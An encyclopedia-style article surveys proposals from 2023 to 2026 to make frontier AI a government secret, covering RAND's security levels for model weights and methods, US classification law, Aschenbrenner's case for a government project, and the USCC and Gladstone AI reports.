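# Calls to put frontier AI under government secrecy, 2023 to 2026

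## What it would mean to make frontier AI a state secret

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and they decide for themselves what to publish. Since 2023, a number of commentators, researchers and security consultants, along with a commission of the US Congress, have proposed a larger role for the state. Some would have officials guard the most advanced models, or the research behind them, as government secrets. Others would move the work into a government project, often citing the example of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The proposals differ a good deal in who would control access and what would be secret, and an important distinction is whether the secrecy would cover the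 models, the knowledge of how to make them, or both.

### Model weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, which takes a great deal of computation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison. To use the copy, a thief needs a description of the model's structure, which the thief may be able to work out from the file, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The copy runs without the developer's monitoring or usage rules. RAND knew of at least one case,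 and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel to the report on weights, include new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and tricks that make a finished model run faster. Some of these fill tens of thousands of lines of code, and some fit into a few sentences. The transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, is short enough that experts at a workshop for the study thought such an idea could slip out in an overheard phone call or in conversation at a party. (Google researchers published it in 2017, so nobody had to steal it.)

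Methods like these are worth stealing because they reduce the need for computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computation a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained a year's worth of better methods could do with one chip what had previously taken almost three (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). Stolen weights give a thief one finished model that can be used immediately, while a good training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards. But using a method requires chips, data and engineers, so a criminal group that stole one would have to become something close to an AI lab or sell the method to one.

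The two also need different protection. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a developer can keep every copy on a few guarded servers, let staff use the model only through software that does not give them the weights, and limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to transfer. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some thought them very useful and little hindrance to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it.

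Ideas can't be kept on a guarded server the way model weights can, because researchers carry them on laptops, in chat messages and in their heads. Protecting ideas therefore means restricting people. The main measure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalization, which limits each person to the knowledge their work requires. At the strictest level they add a ban on remote work, limits on travel, living quarters on site, and a rule that nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments. That last rule would hinder AI research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Workshop participants generally acknowledged both the need for strong measures and their drawbacks, whichever they emphasized, but disagreed over whether particular secrets justified them. Guarding weights alone demands much less of a lab than guarding its research, which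 requires guarding the weights too because they can reveal some of the methods behind a model.

Several proposals state their demands in terms of the five security levels that RAND set out in 2024, each defined by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 to stop professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort, SL3 to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL4 to stop the standard operations of leading state hacking services. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Its many requirements include eight independent layers of defense and keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.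 Its experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top ones. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever much hinder a top-priority state operation. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn the highest level into detailed requirements.

### Classification, clearances and SCIFs

Classification is a government's formal designation of information as secret. In the United States, the rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms that the order still governs the system. Officials use three levels: Confidential if they expect disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally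 grave damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify information in the first place, and the information must belong to one of eight listed categories. One category, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", is broad enough to include AI.

The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, a condition that matters more for private labs. Under this order, an official cannot simply classify a model that a company trained on its own chips with its own money. The government would first have to gain control of the model, for instance by contract or purchase, or Congress would have to pass a law. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, or to classify anything to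 restrain competition.

Classification is meant to expire, normally after ten years and in most cases after no more than 25, but declassification can be slow. According to ISOO, the panel that hears final appeals over declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need to know", so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance may not read a Top Secret file unrelated to their job.

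The most sensitive intelligence material carries the further label Sensitive Compartmented Information, and people work on it in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building secured for the purpose. Similar conditions at an AI lab would roughly resemble the top level in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, with isolated and physically hardened facilities, shielding against the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and no connection to outside networks. Construction and official approval can take years. AI companies also sell access to their models over the internet, so a model in commercial use cannot sit wholly inside such a building, even if the research that produced it does.

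### The "born secret" rule

Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission but kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information, as Quist (2002) recounts in *Security Classification of Information*. The Act called the protected material "Restricted Data". Under the 1954 Act, as the Department of Energy explains in *Restricted Data*, the term covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for what the government has since released.

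Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it and wherever they got their facts. Zhang and Henderson give two examples of this rule's reach in *AI “Born Secret”?*. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had based on public material and interviews. The government argued that bringing the concepts together created the danger, and a judge, with some misgivings, issued a preliminary order against publication.

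The rule already bears on AI models that can reveal nuclear weapons information. Zhang and Henderson think a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, and that published weights might themselves be born secret if anyone could extract such information from them. They are less sure about a model whose developer can filter its answers, where perhaps only the outputs would count. The rule does not make AI research as such a secret, and extending it to training methods would take a new statute. Mark and Scher favor classifying dangerous research, but in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) they expect a hard fight in court. Judges presume that a ban on publishing research violates the constitutional right to free speech unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think that right probably protects algorithms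 but not weights. If so, weights would be legally easier to keep secret than algorithms, as they already are technically.

### Four arrangements, four questions

Public debate runs together at least four arrangements that differ in law and in effect.

Company secrecy is already in place. Leading labs had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and when RAND wrote about the model in 2024, it could give only an outside estimate of the computation behind it and a rumored quantity of training data. OpenAI told VentureBeat, for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it offers its best models to outsiders as an online service to keep the weights and source code under control. Not every developer followed; the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, went on publishing technical reports. But for the leading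 American labs, the argument over state secrecy is mostly about who controls the secrecy and how strong it is.

Secrecy can be effective without a government order. Mark and Scher write that before the Manhattan Project, the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One of those papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

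Government help with security leaves the company in charge. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) list what agencies could offer: joint work on standards, intelligence about threats, break-in attempts by government hackers to find weak points, and access to the government's system for vetting staff. The company may decline this help, as it may decline the voluntary review of new models under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026.

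Compulsory classification of private work would go much further, without changing who owns the company or its labs. Officials or a statute would determine which of the company's results were secret, and an employee who published them could go to prison. The Atomic Energy Act is the usual precedent.

In a government project, the state owns or runs the work, either by nationalizing existing companies or by starting a new program, as in the essays of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Ordinary classification rules apply without any new secrecy law, because the government produces the information or has it produced. A limited example is the AI platform for scientific research that the Department of Energy runs under the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The platform is subject to classification rules where they apply, but its purpose is to use AI in science,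 not to take over the building of frontier models.

These arrangements differ in what becomes secret, who holds it, who decides, and what compels people to comply. The proposals can be compared on the same four points.

| Arrangement | What becomes secret | Who holds it | Who decides | What compels obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy | Whatever the company chooses, usually weights and methods | The company | Its management | Employment contracts and trade-secret law |
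| Government help with security | The same, with better protection | The company | Its management, with official advice | Nothing beyond the company's own rules |
| Compulsory classification of private work | Whatever officials or a statute designate | The company, under government rules | Officials or Congress | Criminal penalties and court orders |
| Government project | The project's weights and methods | The government or its contractors | The government | Clearances, contracts and criminal law |

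Some proposals do not fit a single row of the table. Mitch and colleagues also describe a regime in which Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, backed by inspections, penalties and the power to suspend operations. The state would compel companies to protect their secrets, but would not decide what those secrets are or forbid companies to publish them. Of the approaches they compare, they expect this one to achieve the most security and burden the industry most, and voluntary help to achieve the least security and burden the industry least.

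## The argument for a secret government project: Leopold Aschenbrenner

The best-known case for a government project is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis's *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, it did so because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which the company regarded as leaking sensitive information. Alongside the essay, he launched an investment fund based on the same expectations about AI.

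Two of its chapters argue for secrecy. "Lock Down the Labs" sets out what the AI companies should protect and how, and "The Project" predicts that the government will end up in charge of the work. Both depend on his expectations about AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them).

### From military power to a government project

In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He uses "AGI" to mean models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research and make a decade of progress in about a year. He calls this an intelligence explosion and expects it to produce superintelligence by the end of the decade.

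*IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* makes the military part of the argument, using the 1991 Gulf War as its example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would do decades of weapons research in that time. He thinks the leader could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. He also values the lead for safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months to make sure its systems were under control, but he expects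 it would race on without checking if it were only two months ahead.

He also thought China could catch up despite American limits on chip exports. China builds power plants much faster than the United States, and in the decade before the essay it added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. China lacked the best AI methods, but Aschenbrenner thought it could simply steal them.

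According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the labs in 2024 had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. A Google engineer whom US prosecutors had recently charged got code out of the company by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDF files. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any lab, yet its AI division, Google DeepMind, placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4.

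He believes better private security could stop ordinary industrial espionage, since some trading firms keep methods secret that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he doesn't think a company could stop a state that made the theft its top priority. His main evidence is an estimate from an unnamed security expert, who thought China could probably steal an AGI's weights even if the companies ran a crash security program on their own, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance of theft below ten percent. This is one person's judgment, and RAND's experts disagreed on the point.

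The government, on the other hand, can vet people intensively, imprison them for leaking, defend a site physically and draw on the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of America's electronic spying. Aschenbrenner admits that its own record is imperfect. One of his examples of what foreign spies can do is the theft of 22 million security clearance files, and they took those from the US government. The security he has in mind includes:

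- data centers with no connection to outside networks ("airgapped"), with guards and fortifications on a par with the most secure military bases
- the same protection for the data centers that run finished models, which he expects to be larger and worries that people will neglect
- hardware encryption, close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain, and strict limits on anything the project takes from outside
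- all research staff working from a SCIF
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave
- rigid limits on what each person knows, and approval from several people before anyone runs code
- continual break-in tests by the NSA or a similar body

Under these rules, the labs could no longer sell access to their most advanced models. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses would follow once the danger had passed. Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and private companies ran nuclear power plants after the government built the bomb.

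*IV. The Project* gives further reasons for the state to take charge, arguing that no chief executive should command what amounts to the country's most powerful weapon, that commercial rivalry makes it hard for any lab to slow down for safety, and that only a government can make other countries accept limits on superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly reason enough. He expects officials to act late and then suddenly, as they did in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars to respond to Covid. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, or the discovery that Chinese spies had been inside the labs all along. By 2027 or 2028, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and the project would begin.

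Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls "descriptive", is that the government will take charge whether anyone likes it or not. He thinks the labs would probably work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He doesn't expect literal nationalization, with the military employing the labs' researchers, though he allows that it might happen. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). Congress would have to fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its leaders, since even the vice president knew nothing about the bomb during the Manhattan Project. He notes that this arrangement would leave a great deal in private hands compared with nuclear weapons, since companies make parts of those weapons but may never possess a finished one.

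In the chapter, Aschenbrenner also recommends the project, which he calls the only sane option. He argues that if it is coming anyway, it should come early, because securing the labs will take years.

### Why methods come before weights

Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets, but he thought protecting the secrets was more urgent. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have gained little without the methods used to build it. He most feared that in a few years China might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and start one of its own. Data centers secure enough to prevent this would take years to develop, so he wanted that work to start immediately.

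Aschenbrenner wanted the methods protected immediately, because he believed the labs were already inventing the ones that would lead to AGI. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, a limit he calls the data wall, and were looking for ways around it, such as artificial training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In his view, a country without these methods couldn't get past the data wall however many chips it had, but once it learned them, nobody could take them back.

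His estimate of what such secrets are worth starts from how fast methods improve. He estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year, or about 100 over four years. He draws this rate from nine years of public research on image recognition and from a less certain estimate for language models by the research group Epoch AI. It is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain implied by the figure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, and later measurements have put the pace higher.

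Every two years that American labs are ahead in methods multiplies the computing power a rival needs to match them by about 10. A one-year lead therefore multiplies it by about 3, and a four-year lead by about 100. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be "years ahead" as long as they kept their secrets. He valued those secrets at 10 to 100 times the computing power, which corresponds to a lead of two to four years.

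He compares this with what export controls on chips cost China. Huawei's Ascend 910B sold for about $17,000 and performed about as well as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's newer H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and did roughly three times as much work, so the Chinese chip cost two to two and a half times as much for the same work. Aschenbrenner puts the ratio at two to three, and uses three when he compares it with the value of the secrets. On these numbers, one year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the chip controls, and a four-year lead would be worth more than thirty times as much as the controls.

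The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is the length of the lead. Half an order of magnitude a year is the rate at which the whole field improved while, by his own account, labs published nearly everything. It doesn't measure how far one lab's unpublished methods are ahead of a rival's. At that rate, a six-month lead would give an advantage of only about 1.8 times (10^0.25), less than the advantage from the chip controls. Secrecy also can't stop a rival from finding the same methods independently.

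Some people doubt that stolen methods would help China much, because much of the skill in training large models is tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down. In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner agrees that big training runs take such skill, but he thinks Chinese labs already have it. In his view, they would lack the recipe, such as the model's design, which a defector could explain in an hour's call. He still thinks labs can protect their recipes, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, and the lab could vet and watch them.

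Aschenbrenner's historical model is Enrico Fermi's graphite measurement from the fall of 1940, which Leo Szilard helped keep from Germany. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but eventually gave in. Without the American result for comparison, the Germans did not notice that Walther Bothe's measurement, made in Heidelberg a few months later, was wrong. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed their project. The story supports his view that a single unpublished result can matter enormously. It is weaker support for a government project, since the physicists kept this secret without one.

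### Whether security would slow the labs too much

Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that these restrictions would lose the race by slowing American research. If strict security slowed every American lab by 10 percent, he argues, the country would still keep what it discovered. Without security, the labs would work at full speed, but China would get everything they found and the United States would have no lead. On his trend, four years of progress at 90 percent speed would amount to a factor of 63 (10^1.8) instead of 100, but only the United States would have that gain.

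He says the labs don't act on this because they are competing with each other. A lab that slowed down alone would fall behind, while the benefit would go to the whole country, so the arrangement works only if every lab accepts it. He also expects the government to impose strict security eventually, and thinks a lab that had prepared for it would lose less time than one starting from scratch.

The strength of this argument depends on the numbers, and the 10 percent is an illustration that nobody measured. If security instead halved the pace of research and stopped only half the leaks, American labs would keep to themselves a quarter of what they could have discovered at full speed. If ordinary company security already kept a third of those full-speed discoveries from China, the stricter regime would shrink the American lead. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that he thought the labs of 2024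 were keeping almost nothing from China, but he had no way to show it.

### Objections to the forecast

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the growth and military importance of AI but argues that a state takeover doesn't follow. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing are all essential to modern armies, yet governments mostly buy them from private industry. Taking over an industry is expensive, and a state can usually keep its military advantage by guarding the last few steps of production. For example, anyone may learn how to generate electricity, even though a B-2 bomber can't exist without it, because an enemy who lacks the blueprints and the engineers still can't build the bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their supply chain the government oversees.

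Much then depends on whether a model is more like a bomb or like electricity. Tabarrok thinks it may well be a general input, which an army would combine with its own secret data and software. He cites an example from Aschenbrenner's essay, in which GPT-4 alone could solve only about 2 percent of SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, but 14 to 23 percent inside Devin, a coding agent. Much of the value therefore came from what Devin added to the model.

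The Devin example supports Tabarrok's argument less than it seems to. A small company made Devin, and a rival with stolen weights could probably make something similar, but very few organizations could afford to train the underlying model. This suggests that the model is the part most worth protecting. Developers have since trained much of what Devin added into the models. Tabarrok's historical argument has held up better, since the US government had not taken over any of the leading labs by December 2026. He and Aschenbrenner also disagree less than it seems, because Aschenbrenner thinks contracts like Boeing's are likely, and the government already gets its bombers that way. They disagree about whether general-purpose models and the methods behind them need to be secret at all.

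In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) challenges Aschenbrenner's timeline. If leaders believe that a race for survival will be over in three years, they can justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. Kannegieter thinks such measures could stifle the research and collaboration that would make AI safer. With another decade, researchers could make progress on safety and governments could build some trust. Kannegieter also points out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on the same thesis.

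Skeptics of AGI by 2027 argued that language models couldn't reason, would run short of good data, and kept producing false statements. GPT-4 got no more than 10 percent of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. The best model scored 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, compared with an average of 84 percent for people.

Most of that evidence is now out of date. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models still invent facts, though. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI could still be wrong, but not because models can't reason. Kannegieter's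 point about policy doesn't depend on the benchmarks. The closer people think AGI is, the more reasonable extreme measures will seem to them, so getting the date wrong can lead to the wrong level of secrecy.

Other critics argue that the forecast is not merely descriptive, because telling a national security establishment that it will inevitably take over AI makes a takeover more likely. They cite a 2023 doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears on how the great powers had responded to dangers such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that the powers tended to fail when each treated the danger as a matter of its own national survival, and did better when they saw it as a threat to humanity. The critics say Aschenbrenner clearly takes the first view. By their count, his essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

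The critics fear that once officials believe second place means defeat, they won't slow down for safety even with a comfortable lead. The United States went on building the atomic bomb after the German effort had failed, and during the Cold War it worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. The critics also warn that a country might attack first if it expected superintelligence to cancel out its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for first strikes will initially be "tremendous". But he rejects the critics' preferred alternative, an international agreement to hold back, because a country that broke it in secret could gain a decisive advantage within months.

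Part of this criticism has not held up. The critics thought AGI might be so expensive that only a government that believed it faced an emergency would pay for it. If so, spreading alarm would bring AGI closer. Companies have since spent enormous sums without a government project. Still, Aschenbrenner also urged the government to start early, so it is hard to accept that he was only describing the future.

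### Predictions that have come due

Aschenbrenner was right about how fast AI would improve up to 2026. He expected models to be better at raw problem-solving than people with doctorates by 2025 or 2026, and AI results in mathematics in 2026 support that prediction. His date for AGI, the end of 2027, is still a year away.

He was also right about investment in AI, and if anything his forecast was too low. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year, according to figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026). Some of that spending is not for AI, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth in these budgets.

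AI revenue has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner projected. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in six months to $2 billion in February 2024. Extending that trend, he thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. On the same trend, OpenAI's annualized revenue would have reached about $95 billion by the end of November 2026. Fortune (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that it was about $50 billion, which means it had doubled about every seven months instead of every six.

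The forecasts that matter most for secrecy are harder to judge. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether the leak happened, since a successful theft of ideas may leave no trace. He also predicted that, if the secrets held, a few American labs would pull far ahead and openly released models would lag by a couple of years. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and only some months behind. This prediction looks wrong, but it didn't cover the case in which the secrets leaked. Chinese labs might have stolen American methods or developed equally good ones themselves.

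They might also have learned from the American models' answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). A rival needs only access to the model to do this, so locking up the weights and the researchers would not prevent it as long as the company kept selling that access.

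Aschenbrenner predicted a government project between late 2026 and 2028, so it isn't overdue. He expected people in Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A congressional commission and the consultancy Gladstone AI took up the idea sooner, but officials have not moved the labs' researchers to a secure site. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke favorably in June 2026 of partial government ownership of AI companies. A government can own shares in a company without making its research secret. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the labs must own their risks, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). Bessent also said that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system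 with China, the country Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep the technology from.

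## A congressional commission and Gladstone AI take up the idea

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to start a race for AGI. Congress set up the 12-member panel in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. It reports every year and can only advise. In April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a far more detailed study of how a government project might work and how Chinese spies could wreck it.

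### The commission's first recommendation

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists 32 recommendations, ten of them marked as the most important. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members of the bipartisan commission voted for the report.

The commission asked for two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would provide the money. The secretary of defense would give a "DX rating", the highest priority in the government's system for urgent defense orders, to items that AI developers need. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so the project could go to the front of the queue for chips or electrical equipment. The commission named no budget and no agency to run the program.

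The commission also left the goal unclear. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The addition is closer to a description of superintelligence, so Congress would have had to decide whether to fund AGI or superintelligence.

Neither step would make anything secret. The recommendation doesn't mention classification, security clearances or the protection of model weights. In the chapter behind it, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission comes closest to the subject when it asks Congress to keep investors based in China off the boards of American technology startups and to deny them inside information. It also describes the dispute over open models, which some people feared were helping Chinese companies catch up. According to Lovely,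 in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the 793-page report mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend the program, which leaves no room for rules about how secret the program should be. (The commission can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, which the public doesn't see.)

Secrecy can therefore only be inferred from the name "Manhattan Project". Lovely mentions a comment on X that it was telling the commission hadn't called for an "Apollo Project", after the far more public effort to land people on the moon. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, treated the Manhattan and Apollo projects as the same kind of undertaking. He told Axios (2025) that both had relied on contracts with industry, that an AGI program would have to do so too, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Officials could still classify what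 contractors produced for them under the ordinary rules, but the commission gave no guidance on this, so whether they did would depend on the contracts.

### Who wanted it, and on what evidence

Kuiken, a former Senate aide, told Axios he had put the idea to the other commissioners by arguing that they should expect China to surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. When Axios asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair at the time, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

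The warning about surprise seemed justified in January 2025, two months after the report, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests.

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, went further and told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely objects that the report has no evidence for this. It cites China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but that goal comes from a 2017 plan that aimed for an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, which Lovely considers an ordinary industrial ambition. He also found technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". The commission's own chapter put the United States ahead in chips, computing power and models, and cited estimates that Chinese companies were at least one or two years behind. It attributed some of China's difficulties to the inefficiency of state-directed innovation,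 although a program of contracts with private companies would work differently.

Lovely doesn't rule out that China was racing. DeepSeek's success showed that a Chinese company could build a model close to the best American ones, but not that the Chinese government had a national AGI program. The commission had a reasonable argument for preparing for a surprise, but very little evidence about what China intended.

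The proposal got no quick result. In February 2025, Axios reported that Congress was mostly occupied with the budget and that commissioners were still taking the report around to lawmakers and officials. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that OpenAI was also asking for government funding for AI, though that doesn't mean it wanted a government project. Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that American leadership in AGI was vital, but they thought modeling the effort on something as narrow as the Manhattan Project would be a strategic mistake. They preferred the model of the Apollo program, which they described as an effort by the whole of society.

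The commission's top recommendation changed in 2025 to a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission still wanted a big technology initiative, but one centered on quantum technology, Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports.

In March 2026, *Two Loops*, by a USCC working group, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, but its argument was about China's use of open models. It argued that these models need less computing power to deploy and that Chinese manufacturers can use them to gather industrial data that nobody else has, so China could gain an advantage in AI even if American chip controls worked. A secret American project would not affect that advantage, because the data come from Chinese factories.

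Kuiken had moved in the same direction. In August 2026 the commission published a report on how China uses data. Kuiken, by then vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The commission's annual report that November made 30 recommendations and focused on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

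### Gladstone AI's picture of the labs

Gladstone AI advises the US government on the security risks of AI and wrote an action plan for the government in 2024. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote its study of a national project, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 people. These included former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, researchers and executives at the leading labs, former government hackers, constitutional lawyers and data center builders.

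Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers argue neither for nor against a project. That is formally true, and they want many of their measures whether or not a project goes ahead. But they write that America has a "historic opportunity" to build superintelligence, and they spend far more pages on how to make a project succeed than on whether to have one.

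The Harrises' main claim is that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. If so, they argue, the United States has no lead to lose. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies do so freely, so a breakthrough at a private lab might reach China's military before America's. The Harrises think that if a lab came close to superintelligence, China would probably steal what it needed, sabotage the lab, and have its own companies finish the work.

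Researchers told the Harris brothers, much as Aschenbrenner had argued, that a ten-minute conversation could give away an insight that would let a rival train a model ten times as efficiently. The brothers' public example is DeepSeek's V3 model, in which three fairly simple techniques together improved efficiency more than tenfold. This supports their point that methods are valuable, but DeepSeek developed the techniques in China and then published them, so it also shows a Chinese lab making progress without spies. The Harrises accept that Chinese labs would be serious rivals even without espionage, so even perfect security might not produce a lead.

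The brothers pay much more attention to sabotage than Aschenbrenner does. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center with former special forces soldiers, one of whom described an attack that would cost $20,000 to $30,000. The data center's head of security thought the attack would disable the $2 billion site for at least six months. The brothers say a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage could also make a project's weights easier to steal. If China disabled a secure data center during a race, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure one.

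Much data center equipment is vulnerable before it arrives. Chinese factories make many of the electrical parts, and some parts have no other supplier. A Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers and keep running when the server is off. An attacker who controlled those chips could get into the server at a level below the operating system.

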